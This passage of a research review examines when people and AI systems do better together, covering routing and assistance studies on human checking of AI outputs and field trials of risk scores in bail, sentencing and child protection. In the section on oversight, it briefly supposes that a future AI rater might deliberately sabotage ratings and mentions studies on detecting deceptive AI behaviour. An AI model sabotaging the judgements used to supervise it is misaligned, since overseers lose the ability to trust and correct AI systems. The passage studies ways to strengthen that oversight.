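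People gave the algorithm's estimate much more attention when they saw it only occasionally, even if the timing was random. Rarity alone therefore made them trust the algorithm more, without helping them judge when it was right. The trained model also hid many of the estimates that were worse than the person's own. Showing every estimate can do considerable harm. In Green and Chen's data, people's first estimates were more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and seeing the algorithm's estimate made 32% of those first estimates worse.

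Whether the trained model produced complementarity depends on how accuracy is measured. People using it scored 0.781 on the measure in the table, below the algorithm's 0.801. On a second measure, one minus the size of the error, they scored 0.622, above the algorithm's score of about 0.60. That higher score may come from more extreme estimates, because the second measure gives higher scores to extreme answers. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, an answer of 30% scores 0.58 on average, while an answer of 0% scores 0.70. People using the trained model also raised fewer false alarms than people who always saw the algorithm's estimate, but they missed more of the defendants who broke their release terms (51% compared with 42%).

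This method saves no time on the first judgement, because the model uses the person's estimate as an input. But people have to reconsider only about a third of their answers.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated a simpler policy that uses only the AI's probability to decide whether each case goes to the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. For airspace opacity, if a missed diagnosis is serious enough, the best policy gives 51% of cases to radiologists and withholds the AI's prediction in most of them. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, showing them the prediction would be best in many more cases. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles between radiologists and AI, in an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

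An experiment with a language model suggests that people's view of their own expertise also affects how they use advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people AI advice on a series of personal finance decisions. One group received advice on every decision, and the other on only some. The researchers chose at random when to withhold advice, but told participants that the system advised selectively.

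People who considered themselves experts were more likely to accept advice when it was given only in selected cases, while others tended to be less likely to accept it. Self-described experts who received advice every time accepted it less and less as the experiment went on, apparently because comparing it with their own judgement was tiring. Withholding some of the advice reduced this decline. But the advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help. With a model that makes mistakes, the same increase in acceptance would also lead people to accept more wrong answers.

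## Routing and assistance tested together on the checking of AI outputs

AI companies use human judgements to train and supervise their systems. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. If raters mistake a convincing false answer for a true one, training rewards the false answer. Companies also use human ratings to train and test AI raters, which then judge far more answers than people could, so a human rater's error can affect many of those judgements.

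Three linked studies tested whether routing and assistance could make such judgements more accurate. Rishub Jain co-led the first while at Google DeepMind and directed the other two. Participants' tasks included judging whether a sentence was true, whether a plan was safe and whether an AI assistant had behaved honestly. All three studies used confidence-based routing, which keeps the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is above a threshold and uses a person's answer otherwise. This method is similar to learning to defer but simpler, because it uses a threshold instead of a trained rejector.

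### What routing gained in fact-checking

*Human-AI Complementarity* used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users, and took the majority view of three specially trained raters as the truth. The AI fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence. In each run, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its final answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 usable runs ended in "accurate", the answer was "accurate" with 60% confidence.

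The AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and people's majority vote 80.6%. The router gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or less. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote on these sentences gave a net gain of about 30 correct answers and raised total accuracy to 89.3%. This is complementarity, because the combination was more accurate than either the AI or the majority vote alone.

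Routing worked because the AI's accuracy fell more than people's on the sentences where the AI had low confidence. Compared with the full set, the AI's accuracy on these sentences was 27 points lower, while people's was only 9 points lower. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

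### Evidence without the verdict

The researchers then tried to improve people's answers on the low-confidence sentences. They compared nine forms of assistance with a control group, using about 72 people for each. These are the results for individual raters in three of the groups:

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
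| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (implied by the rest of the row) |

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the verdict was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The verdict was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. People who saw only search results and quotations had to reach their own conclusions. A quotation can be accurate and relevant even if the AI misreads it, so these people could use what the AI found without copying its reasoning mistakes.

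Another group of raters saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, which is not clearly different from the result without assistance. They may have skipped much of the text, which was twice as long as in any other group. Paying raters for accuracy did not make them less likely to follow wrong verdicts. Every form of assistance made raters slower.

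The advantage of showing evidence is less certain than it appears in the table. Its p-value was 0.023, but showing evidence was the best of nine forms of assistance. If none of the nine had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be roughly a one in five chance that at least one would differ this clearly from the control group.

In a larger follow-up, the majority vote of people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, which raised the routed total from 89.3% to 91.3%. Much of this rise may have come from practice, because many of these raters had taken part before and the researchers compared them with the unassisted raters from the first round. In a later round with practised raters in both groups, evidence no longer made a clear difference. Individuals without assistance were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, and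 seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. With majority votes, routing reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence, so the gain from routing persisted with new answers to the same sentences.

### Two tests on a wider range of questions

Xu and colleagues tested both routing and assistance on 1,586 questions, including web research, long reading passages, graduate-level science and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. They set the routing thresholds on 634 questions and tested them on the other 952. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination was right 69.3% of the time, or on about four more questions than the AI alone.

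The person was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. When only one of them was right, it was the AI about three times in four, so choosing the person's answer required strong evidence. The routers kept the AI's answer for 93% to 99% of questions.

The study was also too small to settle whether the gain of 0.4 points was real. The researchers estimate that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect of this size, barely more than the 5% chance that the usual test will report an effect when there is none. The participants were lay people, and experts might have corrected more of the AI's errors in subjects such as chemistry.

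*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* started with a more promising balance between human and AI accuracy. The study collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time, and the most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time. An oracle that chose the correct answer whenever either was right would have reached 78.0%.

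The researchers tested 260 configurations, varying the set of questions, the measure of AI confidence, how they calibrated it, and whether they paired people with Sonnet or Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each configuration they reported the routing policy that did best on the test questions, a choice that favours routing. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source. On all the test questions together, though, the best router for Sonnet and unassisted people gained 0.9 points over Sonnet alone, out of about 12 that an oracle could have gained.

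Some of those 12 points were probably unattainable. On questions about which of two replies a user had preferred, people were right 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%. On questions about whether a message was deceptive, both were right 47% of the time. These results are close to chance, yet the two sets account for about a third of the opportunity on the test questions, and some of that is likely to be luck.

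The researchers also selected tasks on which AI made many mistakes, and rejected several others because AI already answered nearly every question correctly. The opportunity for improvement they found may therefore be larger than in checking AI outputs generally.

### Why better calibration did not help

Recalibrating the AI's confidence did little to improve routing. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. Recalibration lowers the stated confidence to 70%, which is accurate, but the 30 wrong answers still have the same score as the 70 right ones. If people would be right on 60 of these questions, and nothing else distinguishes the questions, the best policy is to keep all 100 of the AI's answers, including the wrong ones that people would have got right.

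A router needs a score that separates right answers from wrong ones. Common recalibration methods stretch or shrink the scale but keep the cases in the same order, so a threshold adjusted to the new scale selects the same cases as before. Recalibration can still help a router that compares a person's confidence with the AI's, because it puts both on the same scale, but it can't separate answers that have the same score.

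In the safety study, the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. For people, the researchers used the level of agreement among the three raters, which had an AUC of 0.64. Xu and colleagues tried 39 raw and recalibrated measures of the AI's confidence on 306 questions about deceptive AI behaviour, and all had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than guessing.

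Calibration can also look better than it is when researchers pool different tasks. An AI might be overconfident about one kind of question and underconfident about another, so its average confidence matches its average accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, recalibration reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy to between 4 and 9 points across all questions, but the gap within a single set of questions was still 14 to 18 points.

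A score that identifies the AI's errors may not identify the cases where people do better. The researchers looked at questions on which no more than three of Sonnet's five answers agreed, and compared people with Sonnet on those that only one of them got right. People were right on 33 of the 50 questions about cultural knowledge but only 11 of the 28 reasoning puzzles. Sonnet's uncertainty was therefore a reason to consult people about cultural knowledge but not about reasoning puzzles.

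An AI can also make the same mistake every time it answers a question. On 39 of the questions about whether a household robot should carry out an unsafe task, people were right and all five of Sonnet's answers to each question were wrong. A router that relied on agreement among the AI's answers kept Sonnet's wrong answer on all 39.

### How assistance removes what routing needs

Assistance could make routing more useful by improving people's answers on the questions that the AI gets wrong. The safety study found the opposite. In one condition, top-N assistance, people saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason but no confidence score. The published percentages imply these joint error tables:

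| | People without assistance | People with top-N assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Only people right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| Neither right | 22.0% | 27.6% |

People's overall accuracy hardly changed, falling from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The oracle ceiling dropped from 78.0% to 72.4% because people's errors had become more like Sonnet's.

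With assistance, people also became more accurate on the questions that Sonnet got right, but routing removed most of this benefit because a router can take many of those answers directly from Sonnet. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, routed answers were still 7.2 percentage points less accurate when people had assistance. Automation bias therefore does more damage with routing than when people make every decision, because a routed system relies on people mainly to correct the AI.

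Showing several answers was meant to help people notice when the first one was wrong. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, participants who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on the other.

The other method, subtask delegation, had a similar effect. The AI breaks a question into parts, answers those it is confident about and leaves the rest to a person. With Gemini, people's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the cases Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The method often left people little to do. On the cultural questions, for example, Gemini answered 96% of the parts, so participants mostly reviewed its answers.

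Xu and colleagues had already found that the success of subtask delegation depends heavily on the question. On 20 difficult research questions, it raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 45% to 55%, since people could look up each missing fact separately. On 17 questions about deceptive behaviour, it produced no right answers. The AI had divided the topic of each conversation into subtasks. For example, it turned a conversation with a supposedly helpful tutor into ten questions about gardening, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

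### How strong the evidence for this mechanism is

The safety study's comparisons between assisted and unassisted people are observational. The data for each condition came from separate studies over about a month, and there is no record that participants were randomly assigned, so the groups could differ in skill or effort. In one set of 640 questions, only 11 people gave all the unassisted answers, while 43 took part in subtask delegation.

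However, assisted people did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. A difference in general skill would not easily explain this, because more skilled participants should do better in both cases. Some of the losses may have occurred because the assistants could not search the web, whereas the versions of Sonnet and Gemini used for comparison could do so on the research and cultural questions. On the research questions, top-N assistance lowered people's accuracy by 26 points.

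Xu and colleagues' results support only part of the mechanism. On 122 questions where the AI was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers. Individual accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Assistance therefore seemed to help most where the AI was already right and human help was least needed, but it did not reduce the number of AI errors that people corrected. The difference between the two gains could also be due to chance.

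The fact-checking experiment provides the strongest support because the researchers split one pool of raters into groups and tested them at the same time. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the evidence shown to raters clearly reduced their accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong. Showing them the evidence alone did not, which suggests that assistance does not necessarily make people's errors resemble the AI's.

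### The case for engineering complementarity

The researchers behind these studies think that the opportunity is real and that better methods could use it. Sampura Research's *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* explains that some of them, including Jain, have since left Google DeepMind to start a nonprofit devoted to the idea, which gives them a stake in the answer. They also have reasons other than present accuracy for keeping people involved. An AI rater may share blind spots with the system it checks, and a future one might deliberately sabotage the ratings. Some judgements are also about what people want, and people have to confirm an AI's predictions of that.

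Part of their evidence is that people's errors overlap less with an AI's errors than a second AI's do. On the safety study's test questions, the correlation between people's errors and either model's was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. The oracle ceiling was 79.1% for Sonnet and people but 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini, although people and Gemini were almost equally accurate alone. Random mistakes by people would also lower the correlation, so these figures do not prove that people knew something the models didn't.

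Specific patterns in the disagreements are more persuasive. Each cultural question listed four statements to mark as true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 96 questions, and the reverse happened on 23. When it marked exactly one, only people were right on 20 questions and only Sonnet on 133. A router that used people's answers only when Sonnet marked more than one statement as true would have got 73 more of the 1,227 questions right than Sonnet did, a gain of six percentage points.

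A router could follow this rule because it depends on Sonnet's answer and not on the correct answer. But the researchers found the pattern after seeing the results, and it may reflect the design of the questions more than cultural knowledge. All but 86 of the questions had exactly one true statement, so telling Sonnet this might produce much of the same gain without involving people.

Patterns found in one set of questions may also fail in another. The researchers turned the human strengths that Xu and colleagues had identified, such as noticing social manipulation, into written instructions for an AI router, which assigned each new question to a person or the AI. Across the eight sets of questions, the router scored an average of 1.1 percentage points lower than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. It scored 4.6 points higher than the AI on the questions about deceptive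 messages but 6.9 points lower on the cultural ones.

The researchers suggest two ways to preserve people's corrections of the AI's errors: showing evidence without the AI's verdict, and asking for a person's own answer before showing any advice. They want to test both on questions that the AI gets wrong with high confidence, which confidence-based routing may never send to a person. Asking first would also record the person's unaided answer, which a router could still use if the advice changed their mind.

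## Trials in courts and child protection

In courts and child protection, researchers often can't compare every answer with the truth, as they could in most of the studies described so far, because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe. This is called the selective labels problem. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that defendant would have committed a crime if released. If social workers visit a family and arrange help, nobody finds out what would have happened to the child otherwise.

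These decisions have aims besides accurate prediction. A judge may think it worse to jail a harmless person than to release someone who commits a minor crime. That judge will release more people, and police will rearrest more of them, even if the judge ranks defendants by risk perfectly. Anyone who counted only new arrests would mistake this leniency for poor prediction.

### How missing outcomes bias the comparison

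Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and 30 of them would be arrested again if a judge released all 100. The judge notices in court which defendants seem unstable, and releases 60. Nine of those 60 are arrested again, a rate of 15%. The other 21 who would have been arrested again are among the 40 in jail.

Researchers want to know how an algorithm would have done if it had also released 60 people. The records are identical, so the algorithm can only pick 60 people at random, and on average 18 of them would be arrested again. But the court has outcomes only for the people the judge released. If the researchers apply that group's 15% rate to the algorithm's 60, they will expect nine new arrests instead of 18 and wrongly conclude that the algorithm is as good as the judge.

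The bias can also favour the judge. If the judge misreads people and releases 24 of the 30 risky defendants, the observed rate is 40%, and the same calculation attributes 24 new arrests to the algorithm instead of 18. For defendants with identical records, this method always rates the judge and the algorithm as equal, however good or bad the judge's private information is. An algorithm trained on the court's data has a related fault, because it learns the rate for people whom judges released, not for everyone with that record.

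### How random assignment helps

A court can toss a coin in each case to decide whether the judge sees a risk score. Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new arrest | 560 | 550 |
| Released, new arrest | 140 | 130 |
| Jailed, outcome unknown | 300 | 320 |

With the score, the judge mistakenly released ten fewer people. The number of people the judge jailed needlessly is unknown in both groups, but the change in that number can be worked out. Because a coin decided who was in which group, about the same number of people in each would have had no new arrest after release. If that number is 700, the judge needlessly jailed 140 people without the score and 150 with it. If it is 750, the figures are 190 and 200. Either way there are ten more needless jailings, so the score left the total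 number of errors unchanged. In general,

change in needless jailings = correct releases without the score − correct releases with the score.

This works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. If a judge told defendants that their scores were high, for example, knowing this might change their behavior. Seeing the score in one case must also not change how the judge decides the next one.

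### Laboratory experiments with lay people

Laboratory studies can avoid missing outcomes by using past defendants whom judges released. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen showed online participants descriptions of such defendants, with or without a risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. Seeing the score also tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Green and Chen's second paper that year, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, compared several ways of presenting the score. The finding described earlier, that people did best when they made their own prediction before seeing the score, comes from this paper.

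In Noti and Chen's later experiment on the same task, people who always saw the score made better predictions, but would have done better still by copying it. Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo (2019) found that COMPAS scores acted as anchors. When they changed the score shown for a defendant, participants' predictions shifted in the same direction.

The participants in these experiments were again lay people who never met the defendants. They assessed only defendants a judge had already thought safe enough to release. Real judges could do better because they may know more, or worse because they have more reasons to depart from a good prediction.

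### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. It uses age and criminal history to score the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula combines these scores with local policy and recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of 1,891 first-arrest cases.

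| Judge's decision | Tool's recommendation | Tool hidden (943 cases) | Tool shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Seeing the tool's output raised the judge's agreement with it from 70% to 76% of cases. The judge required cash bail in 25% of cases without the tool and 26% with it. Errors did not change significantly, whether Ben-Michael and colleagues counted needless cash bail, signature bonds followed by a new arrest, or both.

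The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate limits on how well it would have done. The judge didn't see the tool's output in 943 cases. In 195 of them, the judge allowed a signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail, so the outcome is known. If, for illustration, police arrested 50 of those people again, following the tool would have corrected 50 errors and added 145, a net increase of 95. In another 89 cases, the judge required cash bail and the tool did not, so nobody knows what would have happened on a signature bond. If none of those 89 people would have been arrested again, following the tool would have corrected 89 errors, and the lower limit is 6 more errors than the judge made. If all of them would have been arrested again, it would have added 89 errors, and the upper limit is 184 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow such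 limits by also using the other half of the trial.

On the real data, the tool alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did. For new crimes, the comparison of total errors is inconclusive if a needless cash bail counts as much as a signature bond followed by a new arrest, although the tool had a clearly higher error rate among non-white defendants. Across all defendants, the judge was clearly preferable only if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as the other error. In their 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues reported that the judge was clearly better for new violent crimes even when a needless cash bail counts only 0.35 times as much as a signature bond followed by a new violent crime. But only about 5% of defendants had a new violent crime as an outcome, and the tool recommended cash bail for 36%, so most of those recommendations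 had to count as errors.

This comparison reflects strictness as well as skill at prediction. The tool recommended cash bail far more often than the judge required it, and the same scores with a more lenient cut-off might have done better. The recommendation also reflects three risks, so when the outcome measured is new crime, cash bail for someone who would miss court but commit no crime counts as needless.

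Ben-Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that the method classifies decisions using only what a defendant would do on a signature bond. If someone would commit a crime under either decision, cash bail counts as correct even though it would not prevent the crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for deciding when to show the tool's output. Their rule showed it only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores on the other two risks, and lowered the error rate by one percentage point. They also tried replacing the tool with Llama 3, a language model. It too was harsher than the judge and would have imposed more needless cash bail. All these results come from a single judge and from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, so they may not hold for other courts.

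### Judges who override a recommendation

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but often override the recommendation. To separate skill from strictness, they compared each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. They measured pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The data start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

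The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. This makes it possible to estimate the missing outcomes even though the study was not a randomised trial of the algorithm. Suppose that 70% of defendants have a risk score at or below some cut-off. An algorithm with a 70% release rate would release all of them, which no judge does. Among judges who release 60% of this low-score group, 10% of the released defendants commit misconduct. The rate is 12% for judges who release 80% of the group and 13% for those who release 90%. Extending this trend to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% for the algorithm. If a judge who releases 70% of all defendants has a misconduct rate of 16.4%, that judge's overrides have added 2.4 percentage points.

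In the real data, the average increase was 2.4 points, or 15% of the usual misconduct rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The judges who beat the algorithm were similar to the rest in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded data alone. The skilled judges had better results than their imitation, so the information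 outside that data helped them. It mostly added noise to the decisions of the less skilled judges, who had worse results than their imitation.

A survey of the judges gives some idea of what that information was. The skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the less skilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been accused of a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct rates.

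This is the clearest field evidence for Meehl's view of broken legs. Most judges imagined more exceptions than they correctly identified, but a few could recognise real ones. An average over all judges would have hidden those few. A court could in principle use past results to decide which judges should be free to override the algorithm.

The estimates depend on extending the line correctly, though other ways of drawing it gave similar results. They also depend on what judges are trying to achieve. By law, bail judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes, or only violent crimes. The study shows that the skilled judges, using the algorithm, did better than the algorithm alone. Complementarity also requires that they do better with the algorithm than without it, which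 the study can't show because all the judges saw the algorithm's recommendations.

Judges' other aims can affect whether they follow an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Following the algorithm may have protected the judges from criticism without making their decisions more accurate.

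### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gave judges risk scores for a different decision, how long to imprison people convicted of felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but public safety did not detectably improve and imprisonment did not fall. Part of their evidence comes from comparing defendants just above and just below a score cut-off.

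In the 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores shorter ones. These changes did not clearly reduce reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. According to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), the state had introduced the tool to reduce the number of people in prison, but there was no net reduction.

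Stevenson and Doleac think that judges' discretion explains at least part of this. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other objectives and were not just making random mistakes. For example, a judge might give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because they consider young people less to blame, even though young people reoffend more often. A study of prediction would count this as an error, though many people would consider it just. The result is therefore better evidence of how little the tool achieved in practice than of how well judges predict.

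Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research on pretrial and sentencing decisions and similarly concluded that decision aids have so far had modest effects at most.

### Call workers who saw through wrong scores

In child protection, the results are more favourable to human judgement. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and others, studied workers who take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether an investigator should visit the family. A risk score was meant to help them, but a technical fault caused errors in some of its inputs about the family's history, so the workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

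De-Arteaga and her colleagues later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had seen. Workers were more likely to send an investigator when the displayed score was too low than when the same displayed score was correct. These decisions seem to have been sound, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher. According to a later abstract, reproduced in Talking Machines, workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments overall, but workers followed the tool less often when the fault had distorted the score.

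*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out in its summary that the workers could do this because they still had access to the correct family records. Their advantage was different from that of a judge who notices something in court, because a properly calculated score would have used the same records. The study shows that people can protect a system from a faulty algorithm if they can look at the underlying data, but it doesn't show that they can improve on an algorithm that works.

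The researchers also found that investigations led to action more often after the tool was introduced. The share of visited families for whom investigators opened a new case rose from 18% to 21%, and the share they linked to an existing case rose from 19% to 23%. Workers may have become better at choosing whom to investigate, but other things could have changed between the two periods. The figures also cover only families that received a visit, so they don't measure how many children in danger the workers missed.

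### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a trial with 4,681 children in one Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. They could investigate about 30% of reports. For a random half of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child, based on the estimated chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The score had an AUC of 0.76 for that outcome. It mostly reflected the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the current allegation.

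The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency investigated. This deals with part of the selective labels problem, but the records still don't show what would have happened to an investigated child without the investigation.

| Outcome per child | Without the score | With the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
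| Hospital admissions with an injury | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.068 |
| Share in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.004 |

The index combines six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, substance exposure and confirmed maltreatment. Children the agency placed in foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others, and the average effect is about a ninth of that difference.

The 21% fall in injuries would be important if real, but the evidence for it is moderate. Grimon and Mills had specified the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, and they had not planned the analysis of the worst 1%. All six kinds of visit fell, but no single fall was significant at the 5% level. The number of later reports to the agency did not change detectably.

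Teams with the score seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores. Among the children whom teams decided not to investigate, those in the group with the score later suffered slightly less harm. Since the two groups started out alike, this suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising children who were safe. With the score, investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it.

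One possible explanation is that the score saved the teams from searching long, disorganised records, leaving more time for the new allegation. When teams had the score, their meeting notes more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new or old. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Still, Grimon and Mills can't rule out that simply seeing a number reminded the teams to consider the family's history.

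### Did the teams beat the score alone?

Grimon and Mills conclude that people using the algorithm outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone. Their trial supports the first comparison, but no group relied only on the algorithm's score, because state law requires an investigation for some allegations regardless of the family's history. For the second comparison, they simulated a rule under which the 30% of children with the highest scores are investigated.

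The simulation uses the children whose teams did not see the score. When the team's decision matches the rule, the outcome is known. When the team investigated but the rule would not have led to an investigation, Grimon and Mills assume the child would have been no worse off without one, which favours the rule. When the rule would have led to an investigation but the team did not investigate, they try a range of values for how much harm an investigation prevents. Under these assumptions, the rule can't do worse than the teams without the score. For realistic values, the teams with the score had slightly better results than the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

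The comparison is encouraging for the teams because its assumptions favoured the alternative, but it shows only that complementarity is likely. Adding a rule that forced teams to investigate the highest-scoring children would probably have gained little, because the high-scoring children whom teams with the score did not investigate suffered little more harm than the average child in the trial.

The simulated rule would also have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided teams investigated, without an apparent benefit to them. Showing teams the score may have reduced needless investigations of Black children. Among children with below-median scores, unaided teams investigated Black children far more often than others, and this gap largely disappeared when teams saw the score. The size of this change is very uncertain because some of the groups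 compared contained as few as 23 Black children.

In a newer trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. In Colorado, teams also helped children, but without giving more attention to high scores. The fall in reports in Northampton may partly reflect the foster placements, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that others were reporting.

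### Why the results differ

Results from courts and child protection differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. The two child protection trials found that people did better with the algorithm's score than without it, but neither tested the score alone. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm alone, which is a harder test where the algorithm is good. The different comparisons don't fully explain the contrast, though, because people using the tools in Dane County and Virginia did not clearly do better than people alone either.

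Private information is another possible explanation. The Colorado team always knew the current allegation, an important fact that the score left out, and had training on what the score did and didn't cover. Grimon and Mills think this deliberate omission helped because it gave workers a clear reason to keep using their own judgement. It may also have reduced the double counting that misled radiologists, since the score and the allegation were separate pieces of evidence. But judges have private information too, and most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study used it badly. Whether private information helps seems to depend on whether it is relevant and whether people know how to weigh it.

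The tools also differed in how much information they summarised. The Dane County tool used a few facts about age and criminal record, which a judge can read in a minute. The Colorado model used several hundred variables from years of agency records, which a team would have struggled to search in the time available. Workers already had access to nearly all of that information, so the tool may have helped by saving them effort.

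The form of the output could also matter. The Dane County tool recommended a decision, while the Colorado tool gave only a number, which the team looked at after hearing the allegation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who follows it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. A score alone offers less protection from blame, so people may have to think about what it means.

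Finally, the court studies mostly measured errors of prediction, while the child protection trials measured what happened to children. The two measures can favour different decisions. Suppose one child has a 40% risk of serious harm, which another visit would reduce only to 38% because the family already has a caseworker. A second child has a 20% risk, which a visit would halve. By the standard of a prediction study, the agency should visit the first child, but visiting the second would prevent five times as much harm. Grimon and Mills think that workers made choices of this kind, which would explain how outcomes improved even though investigations did not follow the scores.

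These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differ in all of these ways at once. Teams also made the Colorado decisions, while judges usually decide alone. A trial could test some of these explanations by giving one group of teams a score, another a recommendation, and a third only a short summary of the family's history.

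## Trials in medical diagnosis and screening

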